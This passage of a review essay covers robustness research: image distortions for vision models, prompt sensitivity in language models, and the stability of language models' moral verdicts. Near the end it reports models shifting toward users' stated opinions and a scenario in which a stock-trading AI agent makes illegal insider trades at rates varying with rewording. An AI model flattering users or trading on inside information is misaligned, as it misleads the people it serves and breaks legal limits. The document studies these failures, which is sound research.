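The team gives two further reasons to think these distortions are unfamiliar. The first is that the new test pictures are further from LAION than the old ones, with an FID of about 70 compared with about 40. FID uses a trained network to turn pictures into features and then compares the statistics of two collections. The second reason is that models perform worse on the new distortions.

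The second reason is weak, since a distortion can be hard because it hides more of the picture. The team also chose the strengths so that the top level would reduce either people or one standard model to guessing, so part of the difficulty comes from the design. FID is better evidence, but it compares whole collections of images, and Mintun and colleagues found that a few close matches in the training data can be enough to make a network robust. The web certainly contains some photo mosaics and glitch art. The distortions are probably much less familiar than blur or fog, but not completely new.

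Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in total in a darkened booth. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The practice rounds used other distortions so that nobody could get used to the test distortions in advance.

The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, a large network first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, had the best overall score in the team's main results. The last column gives the best person's accuracy on each distortion, so its overall score doesn't belong to any one person.

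| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
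| All six | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on the old corruptions, accuracy on the new ones was usually lower and varied a lot. The old scores were better at predicting how the models ranked on the new set. In about 83% of pairs, the model that did better on the old corruptions also did better on the new ones (Kendall's tau = 0.66). Prior exposure therefore can't explain all of the apparent progress on the old set, because the rankings would then have agreed much less.

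The best models' results also count against the view that such models only handle what they have seen. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people were far better than networks at handling unfamiliar distortions. Here EVA-G beat the best people by a wide margin on three distortions, and a related network nearly matched or beat them on two of the other three. On the last, mosaics, the best person was still ahead by about 4 points.

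However, the models may not recognize objects the way people do. Stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on their strength, and Li and colleagues think that some models pick the right category from the visible background. A network that identifies a boat from the water around it would do well on this test but badly on a picture of a boat in a garage. Models and people also tended to make different mistakes. EVA-G may have had an advantage because it was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which is good practice for recognizing partly covered objects.

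Prior exposure is also a problem for tests of moral reflection. Philosophers may keep their conclusions after hearing a set of objections because the conclusions would survive any good objection, or because the philosophers had already heard these particular objections many times.

### Newer multimodal models

In 2026, researchers tested vision-language models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models take a picture and a written question and answer in words. They were still much more robust to some kinds of perturbation than to others.

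*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on 133 versions of each picture. On a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, the strongest darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. The weakest glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points, and flipping the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3. The models mostly tolerated noise and compression, but resampling the picture to a different resolution lowered some models' accuracy by over 30 points.

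Glass blur is one of the old corruptions, so training on web pictures has not made all of them easy. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models' design is responsible. Most of the models cut a picture into small patches before processing it, and changes that rearrange or distort a patch's contents may do more harm than changes in its brightness. The survey is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

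A model can also look robust because it hardly uses the picture. On a second set of questions, which depend more on reasoning and general knowledge, the smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 31.5% with the picture and about 24% without it. Corrupting the picture raised its accuracy by about half a point on average, so the model would seem extremely robust if judged only by its loss of accuracy. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions about pictures, gives the opposite warning, that good results on clean pictures don't always carry over to corrupted ones.

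Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared 20 ordinary image corruptions with edits that added something meaningful and true but irrelevant to the question, such as extra text or objects. The edits left the original evidence visible and the right answer unchanged. People checked each of the 506 edited pictures.

The team compared six models trained to reason at length against counterparts of the same design that lacked this training. On corrupted versions of the 506 pictures, the reasoning models kept an average of 1.3 points more of their accuracy than their counterparts. When the pictures contained distractions, all six kept less, by an average of 5.0 points. GPT-4o lost 7.5 points to distractions, and the later GPT-5 still lost 3.6.

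Because the models in each pair share a design, this comparison is better evidence about causes than a survey of unrelated models. It suggests that training a model to reason can make it easier to distract while leaving its robustness to poor-quality pictures about the same. Sun and colleagues also read the models' answers for signs of how this happens. They found that 53% of GPT-5's wrong answers mentioned the distraction, compared with 9% of its right ones. Harder questions might explain some of that difference, but it fits the team's explanation that a model reasoning at length can treat an irrelevant detail as evidence and build on it.

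## Prompt sensitivity in language models

A language model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone adds typos, puts the question in quotation marks or rephrases it. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. The changes they test fall into roughly six families.

| Family | Example | How researchers make it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and word changes | "Which planet" becomes "Whcih plan et" | A program swaps letters, splits or merges words, or deletes small words |
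| Formatting | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -" | A program varies capitals, spacing and separators |
| Paraphrase | "Who wrote *Emma*?" becomes "*Emma* is the work of which novelist?" | A person or a language model rewrites the prompt |
| Order | Option A becomes option C | A program shuffles the answer options or the worked examples |
| Irrelevant padding | Historical trivia surrounds the question | A program adds characters, or a language model writes extra text |
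| Register | The question reads like a legal contract | A language model rewrites the prompt in another style |

Researchers have to check that a changed prompt still means the same thing. Shuffling answer options keeps every word, so it rarely changes the meaning unless an option refers to others by letter, such as "both A and B". Other kinds of changes need a closer check. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) require that the correct answer stays the same and that the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with typing errors, deleted small words, merged words or split words. Only five failed, for example because the phrase "greater than" had been broken up. Three people checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

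A question can pass this check and still be much harder to read. The program added a typing error to each word with 50% probability, and that many errors would slow people down too.

Another approach is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a language model rewrite 12,000 instructions using five strategies: paraphrase, irrelevant context, a change of style, vagueness and messy typing. They measured each rewrite's displacement,

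$$\Delta v = v(\text{rewrite}) - v(\text{original}),$$

where $v$ is the embedding. Different strategies moved the embedding in largely unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. This supports treating the strategies as separate families.

The size of these displacements is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Messy typing moved the embedding by 0.36 on average, while vagueness moved it by about 0.07. People would probably consider vagueness the larger change, because adding "if applicable" can alter what a request asks for and a typing error does not.

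### Two early studies

Two studies from 2024 did much to establish prompt sensitivity as a subject, and Sadrieh (2026) summarizes both in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training methods. In one of them, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Because that figure is a maximum, it doesn't show how much formatting usually matters.

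In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of instructions for 20 models on 39 tasks, evaluating more than 6.5 million instances. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a company that chooses a model by its test results might have chosen a different one if the testers had worded their instructions differently.

### Four families compared

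Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. These cover academic subjects, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The team used four families of change:

- *Word changes* include typing errors, deleted small words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- *Padding* puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
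- *Added context* gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrases* are rewrites by GPT-4o of the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

The table shows each model's percent accuracy on the original questions and how many points it lost under the most harmful change in each family.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
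|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

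Every model lost between 6 and 10 points from word changes. This family contains six kinds of change while the others contain three, so it had more chances to include a harmful one. Losses from the other families varied much more between models. GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrase, while Llama 3.1 8B lost half its accuracy from padding and none from paraphrase.

The rank correlation between the eight models' losses is 0.29 for word changes and padding, and −0.48 for padding and paraphrase. Eight models are too few to show that models robust to padding tend to be sensitive to paraphrase, but these results give no reason to infer robustness to one from robustness to the other.

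Even perturbations from the same family can have different effects. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, while adding five spaces did not lower it.

Combining changes usually hurt performance more than making a single change, as it did for Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to Qwen3 8B's prompts on MMLU, accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than under any single change. The effect could also differ considerably depending on which change came first.

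A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six Qwen and Llama models in 63% of cases. Many of these reorderings were small, since even swapping two adjacent models counts and gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. For prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation but 0.63 after adding line breaks. Each condition was run only once, so chance may account for some of the reordering.

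### Flips that cancel out

A model can lose little accuracy even though many of its answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure how often the same question switches between right and wrong. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $D$ be the question, and let $P$ be the version of the prompt. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

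$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{some questions are harder}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{the version matters}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every version, 20 wrong in every version, and the other 20 right in half of the versions. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The 20 unstable questions contribute $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, or about 24% of the total.

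In the experiment, this share was roughly half for most of the Qwen and Llama models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each prompt was run only once, so the calculation can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

Sadrieh makes a related point about prompt templates, which are fixed wordings that a program fills in with each example. Suppose template A works only on the first of two examples and template B works only on the second. Both templates score 50%, so a comparison of their averages shows no sensitivity at all, although changing the template changes every result. Sadrieh measures the hidden part as

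$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template's average scores}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst score on each example}}.$$

In the two-example case, $\rho = 1 - 0/1 = 1$. Across 11 datasets and four models, $\rho$ averaged 54%, so comparing only the templates' averages would miss more than half of the sensitivity.

Offsetting flips help explain why paraphrases look nearly harmless for most models in the table above but very harmful in another experiment. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models to answer it wrongly. They paraphrased only questions that the tested model had originally answered correctly, and counted an error only if a judge model considered the paraphrase equivalent to the original.

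On a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer 34.6% of the time for Qwen2.5 32B and 9.9% of the time for GPT-5. With five paraphrases per question, at least one produced a wrong answer on 71.2% of questions for Qwen2.5 32B and 26.0% for GPT-5.

This test counts only answers that flip from right to wrong, so flips in the other direction don't offset them. It also uses paraphrases designed to cause errors, and the five-try version is closer to a worst-case score than to an average. A model can therefore be robust to ordinary paraphrases but not to carefully chosen ones.

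Some of these errors may be due to chance. Qwen2.5 32B answered only 26% of the original questions correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The model would often get the questions it had guessed correctly wrong on a second attempt, even if the wording stayed the same.

### Changes to the evidence

The changes so far are meant to leave the prompt's content unchanged. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) mostly changed the content. They turned 620 science and mathematics problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They introduced a flaw partway through and compared the result with a separate run of the unaltered task.

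Eight models were scored on four measures: accuracy, progress, whether the information at each step was correct, and whether the reasoning was valid. Accuracy requires a correct final answer reached by a valid process. Progress is the share of steps, from the flaw onward, at which the model completes the current subtask and produces what the next subtask needs. The table gives the average losses in accuracy and progress, in percentage points.

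| What the flaw affects | Example | Accuracy lost | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the problem | Different units or a missing condition | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Evidence | Altered data or a false premise | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | A misleading suggestion about method | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Conclusion | Pressure from a supposed authority | 31.5 | 17.5 |

Altering the evidence lowered the models' accuracy by more than 20 points but barely affected their progress through the task. They often failed to detect that the information was wrong. A test that measured only whether they kept completing steps would make them look robust to bad evidence.

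These losses mean something different from losses caused by typing errors. The reference answer stayed the same when the data changed, so a model that calculated correctly from the altered data was still marked wrong. Failing to question suspicious data is a fault, but changing an answer in response to new data is often warranted. If a necessary condition is missing, the model may be unable to recover the original answer.

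Robustness to some families of perturbation did correlate. If we rank the eight models by accuracy lost, the rank correlation between flawed evidence and flawed reasoning is 0.81. One possible reason is that both require the model to notice a false or unsupported statement before using it. The rank correlation between flawed evidence and pressure on the conclusion is 0.00. Claude Opus 5 lost the least accuracy from the first three families in the table, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least from pressure on the conclusion but was among the models that lost the most from flawed evidence.

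Of the errors that spread beyond the step where they first appeared, 83% were still present at the final step. The models could have corrected themselves in later steps, but they usually didn't.

### How much comes from the measurement?

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers collect and score the answers. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a program read only the letter a model placed inside a special marker. When the prompts included worked examples, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing would give roughly 20% to 25%, so the model probably often failed to put a readable answer in the marker. This failure to follow instructions doesn't show that the model had forgotten the answers.

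The effect was even larger when the models wrote code. Word changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied errors from the prompt into their programs, such as "numbe r" for "number", so a program could fail to run even when its intended logic was right.

Measured prompt sensitivity also depends on how answers are scored. Sadrieh mainly compared the text that a model generated with a reference answer, but also checked to which of several listed answers the model assigned the highest probability. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with the second method for all four models. This doesn't make the second method more accurate, because people who use a model read the text it generates, and a score based on probabilities can hide instability that they would notice.

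Xie and colleagues' scores probably exaggerate sensitivity. They had one model answer all 132,000 prompts (each instruction and ten rewrites) and another grade the answers from 1 to 100. They told the grader to use the full range and to give different scores for even subtle differences, so equally useful answers could receive different scores. They report a "scaling law" in which scores vary less for instructions with higher average scores. This may be partly because scores close to 100 have little room to vary.

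Paraphrases can also make a question easier. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher on GPT-4o's paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may standardize the wording when it rewrites a question, or that models may perform better on text written by models. Either effect could offset sensitivity to paraphrasing and make a model look more robust than it is.

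Robustness can appear to transfer when two perturbations share a measurement problem. Suppose typing errors and padding both cause a model to leave out the answer marker. Training the model to always include the marker would improve its scores under both perturbations without improving its understanding of altered questions.

Newer and larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes in some tests but not in others. GPT-5 made far fewer errors than the other models on Yu and colleagues' paraphrases, and Sadrieh found much less variation between templates for models with 8 billion parameters than for models with about 1 billion. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, however, GPT-5.6 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on unaltered tasks (96.4% against 94.8%) but lost more accuracy when the team introduced a false premise (31.1 points against 21.3).

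Measurement problems can't explain all prompt sensitivity. Lyu and colleagues ran each condition three times and had both people and a language model grade the reasoning. Replacing scientific terms with equivalent expressions still lowered accuracy by about 3 points when the change came early in the task and about 10 points when it came late.

### Training against one kind of change

None of the training experiments described here tested whether a language model trained against one family of prompt changes was robust to another, as Geirhos and colleagues did with image distortions. The experiments do show that robustness can be hard to carry over even within one family.

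Sadrieh compared several ways of training models to give stable answers across phrasings. The simplest mixes many phrasings of each task into the training data. Consistency training also penalizes a model when two phrasings of the same question lead to different output probabilities. Contrastive training makes the model's internal representations of the same question more similar across phrasings, and those of different questions less similar.

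The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 new ones with unfamiliar tasks and templates. Mixing phrasings gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did little to reduce variation between phrasings. Consistency training worked best on Llama 3.1 8B and did badly on the other models. Its results were closer to those of the other methods on the tasks and templates used in training. Sadrieh concludes that the benefits of consistency training don't carry over reliably to new tasks and phrasings.

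Part of the difficulty is that different phrasings of the same examples push a model's parameters in different directions during training. For 57% of the parameters in one model, at least two phrasings led to opposite adjustments, and averaging the adjustments canceled about a fifth of the total change.

For each number, Sadrieh's own method picks the direction with the most total support and averages only the adjustments in that direction. This roughly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example on the two small models, but not on the two larger ones. It narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores much less. So robustness by one measure doesn't guarantee robustness by another, even when the kind of change stays the same.

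Sadrieh's training and test templates all came from one collection of human-written prompts, so the results don't show whether learning to handle new phrasings helps with typing errors or padding.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, trained models to write similar summaries of original and altered articles. They used a similarity score to measure how much the two summaries differed in meaning, where a difference of 0 is a perfect match. For one model on news articles, the average difference was 0.07 after typing errors and deletions, 0.07 after synonym replacement and 0.45 after paraphrasing. Some of this gap may arise because rewriting an entire article changes more than replacing a few words. They also tested models on datasets not used to train them, but with the same three kinds of change.

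Yu and colleagues found that training on their difficult paraphrases improved accuracy on paraphrased questions. This too is a gain within one family.

Changing the prompt instead of the model has given mixed results. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss from typing errors, deleted small words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Other remedies target one kind of perturbation. Sadrieh describes a method that estimates a model's preference for particular option letters from a few reshuffled questions, then corrects for it. We have no reason to expect this to help with typing errors.

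Xie and colleagues tried a broader remedy, a program that rewrites prompts to include technical terms and explicit instructions. Scores became less variable on all six kinds of task they tested. For writing code, the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7 points. But they report these results for all rewriting strategies together, so it isn't clear which families the method helps with. The program also sometimes narrows the request, for example from any program that sorts a list to one that uses a particular sorting method. On creative writing, where a narrower request may be a disadvantage, the average score fell by 8%.

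Language models read text in short chunks called tokens, and typing errors, split words and extra spaces can all break familiar words into unusual tokens. The shared-features rule from the image experiments therefore suggests that training against typing errors might help with split words. There is less reason to expect it to help with paraphrases, which mostly use ordinary words in a different arrangement. To test this, researchers could train a model on typing errors alone, then measure its losses from split words and paraphrases at matched strengths, with repeated runs to establish the noise floor.

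## Moral verdicts of language models under different kinds of change

Unlike most of the questions in the last section, moral dilemmas usually don't have right answers, so tests of moral verdicts mostly measure stability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured it with posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

They collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 and gave them to four language models. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways, which fall into three families:

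- *Surface edits* remove a sentence, change a trivial detail such as the weather, or add an irrelevant remark.
- *Point-of-view shifts* retell the story in the first or third person, without the forum's jargon.
- *Persuasion cues* add a sentence that makes the narrator look better or worse, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

The models made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. A verdict counts as flipped if it differs from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

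On a smaller sample, the researchers varied the protocol by asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions into the system message (a separate text that developers use for standing instructions), or sending the post with no instructions. The table gives the flip rates in percent. The last three columns come from 100 unaltered posts.

| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Noise floor | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
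|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-4.1's stability under some changes did not carry over to others. Its verdicts were the most self-consistent and flipped least often when the point of view shifted, but moving the instructions changed 39% of them, compared with 11% of Claude's.

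Not all surface changes are harmless. Changing the weather in a story rarely mattered here, but the typing errors and other word changes in Romanou and colleagues' tests lowered every model's accuracy.

According to the study's abstract, 37.9% of the dilemmas were robust to surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. The body of the paper doesn't report this share, and uses the same number for something unrelated. It reports that 59% of dilemmas had no flips under surface edits, so the abstract's figure is possible. But that figure probably counts a dilemma if at least one of the four models flipped on at least one of the two point-of-view rewrites, which gives each dilemma eight chances to flip.

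### Counting the noise

The study concludes that surface edits had no effect beyond noise, because the flip rate of 7.5% is below the noise floor of 8.3%. But it calculates the two rates differently. A dilemma counts toward the noise floor if its three runs don't all agree, while a flip means that a single new verdict differs from the majority of those three.

If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will not all agree in 27% of cases, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of those three in only about 12%. A noise floor counted the same way as the flips would be between a third and two-thirds of the published one, or roughly 3% to 6%, depending on how evenly the verdicts split. Surface edits therefore probably did have a small effect. GPT-4.1's flip rate under surface edits was nearly twice even the higher, published floor.

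When surface changes flipped verdicts, the flips went in all directions about equally, as chance flips would. Point-of-view shifts moved verdicts away from blaming one party and toward blaming both or neither. This pattern, along with the size of the flip rate, makes it very unlikely that the point-of-view flips were mostly noise.

A natural idea is to use a model's disagreement with itself to predict which verdicts will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this disagreement on 200 dilemmas with normalized entropy,

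$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of repeated runs that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 if every run agrees, 0.31 if the runs split 80 to 20 between two verdicts, and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common.

The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between this measure and the flip rate, while the body gives 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The lower figures are safer to use because the researchers explain there how they excluded the verdict used to count flips from the entropy calculation. Even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the flip rate, so asking a model the same question many times is a fairly weak guide to whether its verdict will change when the question is rewritten.

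### What changed along with the point of view

The point-of-view result is hard to interpret because the original posts were already in the first person. For the "first-person" version, Gemini kept the point of view but removed the forum's jargon and every mention of Reddit, and replaced the closing "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?"

The instructions to the judging models changed too. For the original posts, the instructions named the forum, and the models were asked for one of its labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, the instructions described an ethical dilemma, and the models were asked for labels such as "At_Fault".

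Together these changes flipped 21.3% of verdicts while the narrator stayed the same. The third-person version, which also calls the narrator "the main person" and describes events in neutral language, flipped 27.3%. So the change of voice and the more neutral tone together seem to have added only about 6 percentage points.

Some of these flips may be correct, since asking who is at fault is different from asking who is an asshole. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday dinner is at fault, but few people would call her an asshole. This difference could explain why more verdicts blamed both parties after the rewrites, but not why more blamed neither.

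Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge part of the problem, writing that third-person narration works like a change of protocol and that even careful rewrites can alter how deliberate an action seems. To separate the causes, someone could give models the original posts with the new labels and the rewritten posts with the old ones.

The study still shows that stability under surface edits didn't carry over to this combination of changes, but it doesn't establish that point of view was the main reason.

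### A dilemma about tea

One of the persuasion cues had the opposite of its intended effect on a dilemma about caffeine. The narrator's girlfriend often has severe anxiety after consuming caffeine. When she asks him to make her some Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure, hoping she will change her mind, and she feels judged. His post asks whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed her.

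The edited version replaces the user's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." With this change, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, and Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic". If models simply sided with the user, the edit should have helped him.

Nothing he did in the kitchen changed, so a verdict on the act should have stayed the same. A verdict on his character could reasonably change a little, because a man who wonders whether he overstepped is more likely to stop than one who is sure he didn't. But one sentence seems like weak grounds for moving from no blame to sole blame.

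The example is also more dramatic than most. Across all the dilemmas, sentences of this kind flipped 11% of verdicts and raised the share blaming the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

Flips after other persuasion cues are easier to defend. "They've done this kind of thing before" is evidence about the other person if the narrator is honest, and "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is evidence if those people heard both sides. Cues about what others think moved verdicts toward blaming the narrator more than any other cue did, by 4.3 points. The 10.8% flip rate for persuasion therefore includes both reasonable updates and mistakes, and the study cannot separate them.

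Even surface edits can remove something relevant. In one dispute about body image, Gemini deleted the sentence giving the narrator's age, sex, height and weight. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict. But one noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and they agreed on which posts had them no more often than expected by chance.

### Changing how the question is put

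Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than anything else they varied. There are a few reasons to doubt the comparison.

The first three columns of the table use the whole collection of posts. More than half of the verdicts in that collection blame the other party, and these verdicts flip least. For the protocol tests, the researchers chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, so the sample contains many more fragile cases.

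Suppose a change flips 5% of verdicts against the other party and 30% of the rest. Its flip rate would be about 16% on the whole collection and about 24% on the balanced sample. So we can't conclude from flip rates of about 23% that asking for the explanation first matters three times as much as surface edits, or about as much as a change of point of view.

The printed prompts show that the instructions were also shortened and their definitions reworded when they moved to the system message, though the study describes the text as identical. Some of GPT-4.1's 39% may therefore come from the new wording.

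The highest flip rate, 55%, depends on how the researchers sorted free-form replies. When a model received only the post, it usually wrote advice, and GPT-4.1-mini then assigned each reply to one of the five verdicts. Two people sorted 59 of the same replies, a sample that deliberately overrepresented ambiguous ones. They agreed with each other on 68%, but GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one of them on 48% and the other on 56%. It classified 40% of the replies as giving no verdict, compared with 15% to 19% for the people, so many of the apparent flips could be sorting errors.

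The effect is clear on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, where the sorting was much more reliable. Without instructions, the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Among flips that changed whether the narrator was blamed at all, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 went the other way, an imbalance that random sorting errors wouldn't produce.

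A model with no instructions may treat its task as supporting someone rather than judging them. That explains the change but doesn't fully justify it, because the narrator of the post still asks whether they were wrong.

### Arguments in a different order

Real conversations about moral problems usually take more than one message, and people raise considerations one at a time. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 such conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

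Each of the 200 dilemmas had one reason for an action and one against it. In one, someone with a small budget is buying supplies for a charity event and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops. A simulated user either gave both reasons in the first message or gave one, waited for a reply and then gave the other. In both versions the user ended by asking, "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every model's answers, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

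Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages switched it in 10% to 24%. In contrast, adding a remark about the lovely weather changed the average score by less than 0.03.

Tennant and colleagues report switch rates for order and length but averages for the remarks, and averages can hide switches that cancel out. These results seem to show that models ignore irrelevant content but not irrelevant structure, although a fair comparison needs the switch rate for all three.

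The switch rates also have no baseline showing how often verdicts change by chance. The team ran each conversation once, with a single random seed and the temperature at zero, and cites cost as the reason for not using more. As earlier sections showed, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In a conversation, each reply also becomes part of the next prompt, so a small early difference can grow. Some of the switching, which ranged from 13% to 22%, is therefore probably due to chance.

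Chance can't explain the direction of the order effect. When the reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to whichever came last. When both came in one message, the average effect of order was too small to detect. A model therefore needs two scores even for order, one for reasons in the same message and one for reasons in separate messages.

The simulated user was following a script, so the order of the reasons did not indicate which was strongest. An order effect might occasionally be reasonable with real people, who sometimes save their strongest reason for last.

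Tennant and colleagues also tested whether models shift toward the user's opinion. In some conversations, the user said early on what they thought they should do. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted toward that opinion by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale spanning two points, and by up to 1.5 points in individual cases. Claude showed no significant shift.

Claude resisted the user's opinion, but the order of arguments still affected its verdicts. Its verdicts also moved less than the other models' in response to new reasons that plausibly should have mattered. On everyday dilemmas, such reasons moved the other models by up to 0.66 points and Claude by at most 0.4. On dilemmas an AI agent might face, new reasons in favor of acting moved Claude by only 0.15.

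One example suggests that some of this firmness was sensible. A guest wants to expose a resort that exploits local people, then learns that armed guards will search everyone's devices on the way out. The user asks whether to drop the idea entirely. Claude recommended staying safe, memorizing the details and reporting them from home. The danger was a good reason to delay reporting the resort, but not obviously a reason to give up.

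### Rewording a decision to act

Some of the largest effects come from tests in which the model has to act rather than give an opinion. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) used a well-known scenario in which a stock-trading AI agent can trade illegally on inside information. They changed seven things separately, including the company's name, the names of the agent's software tools, the formatting and the wording. They also tested two combinations, for a total of nine classes of rewording, and ran every version 300 times on each of seven models.

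Llama 3.3 70B never made the illegal trade when the companies had certain names, but made it 88.7% of the time in another version. Three other models varied by 49 to 71 points between their lowest and highest rates. Repeating the same version typically changed the rate by only 3 to 10 points, so noise can't account for these gaps. But the gaps are between the most extreme versions, and a typical edit may change the rate much less.

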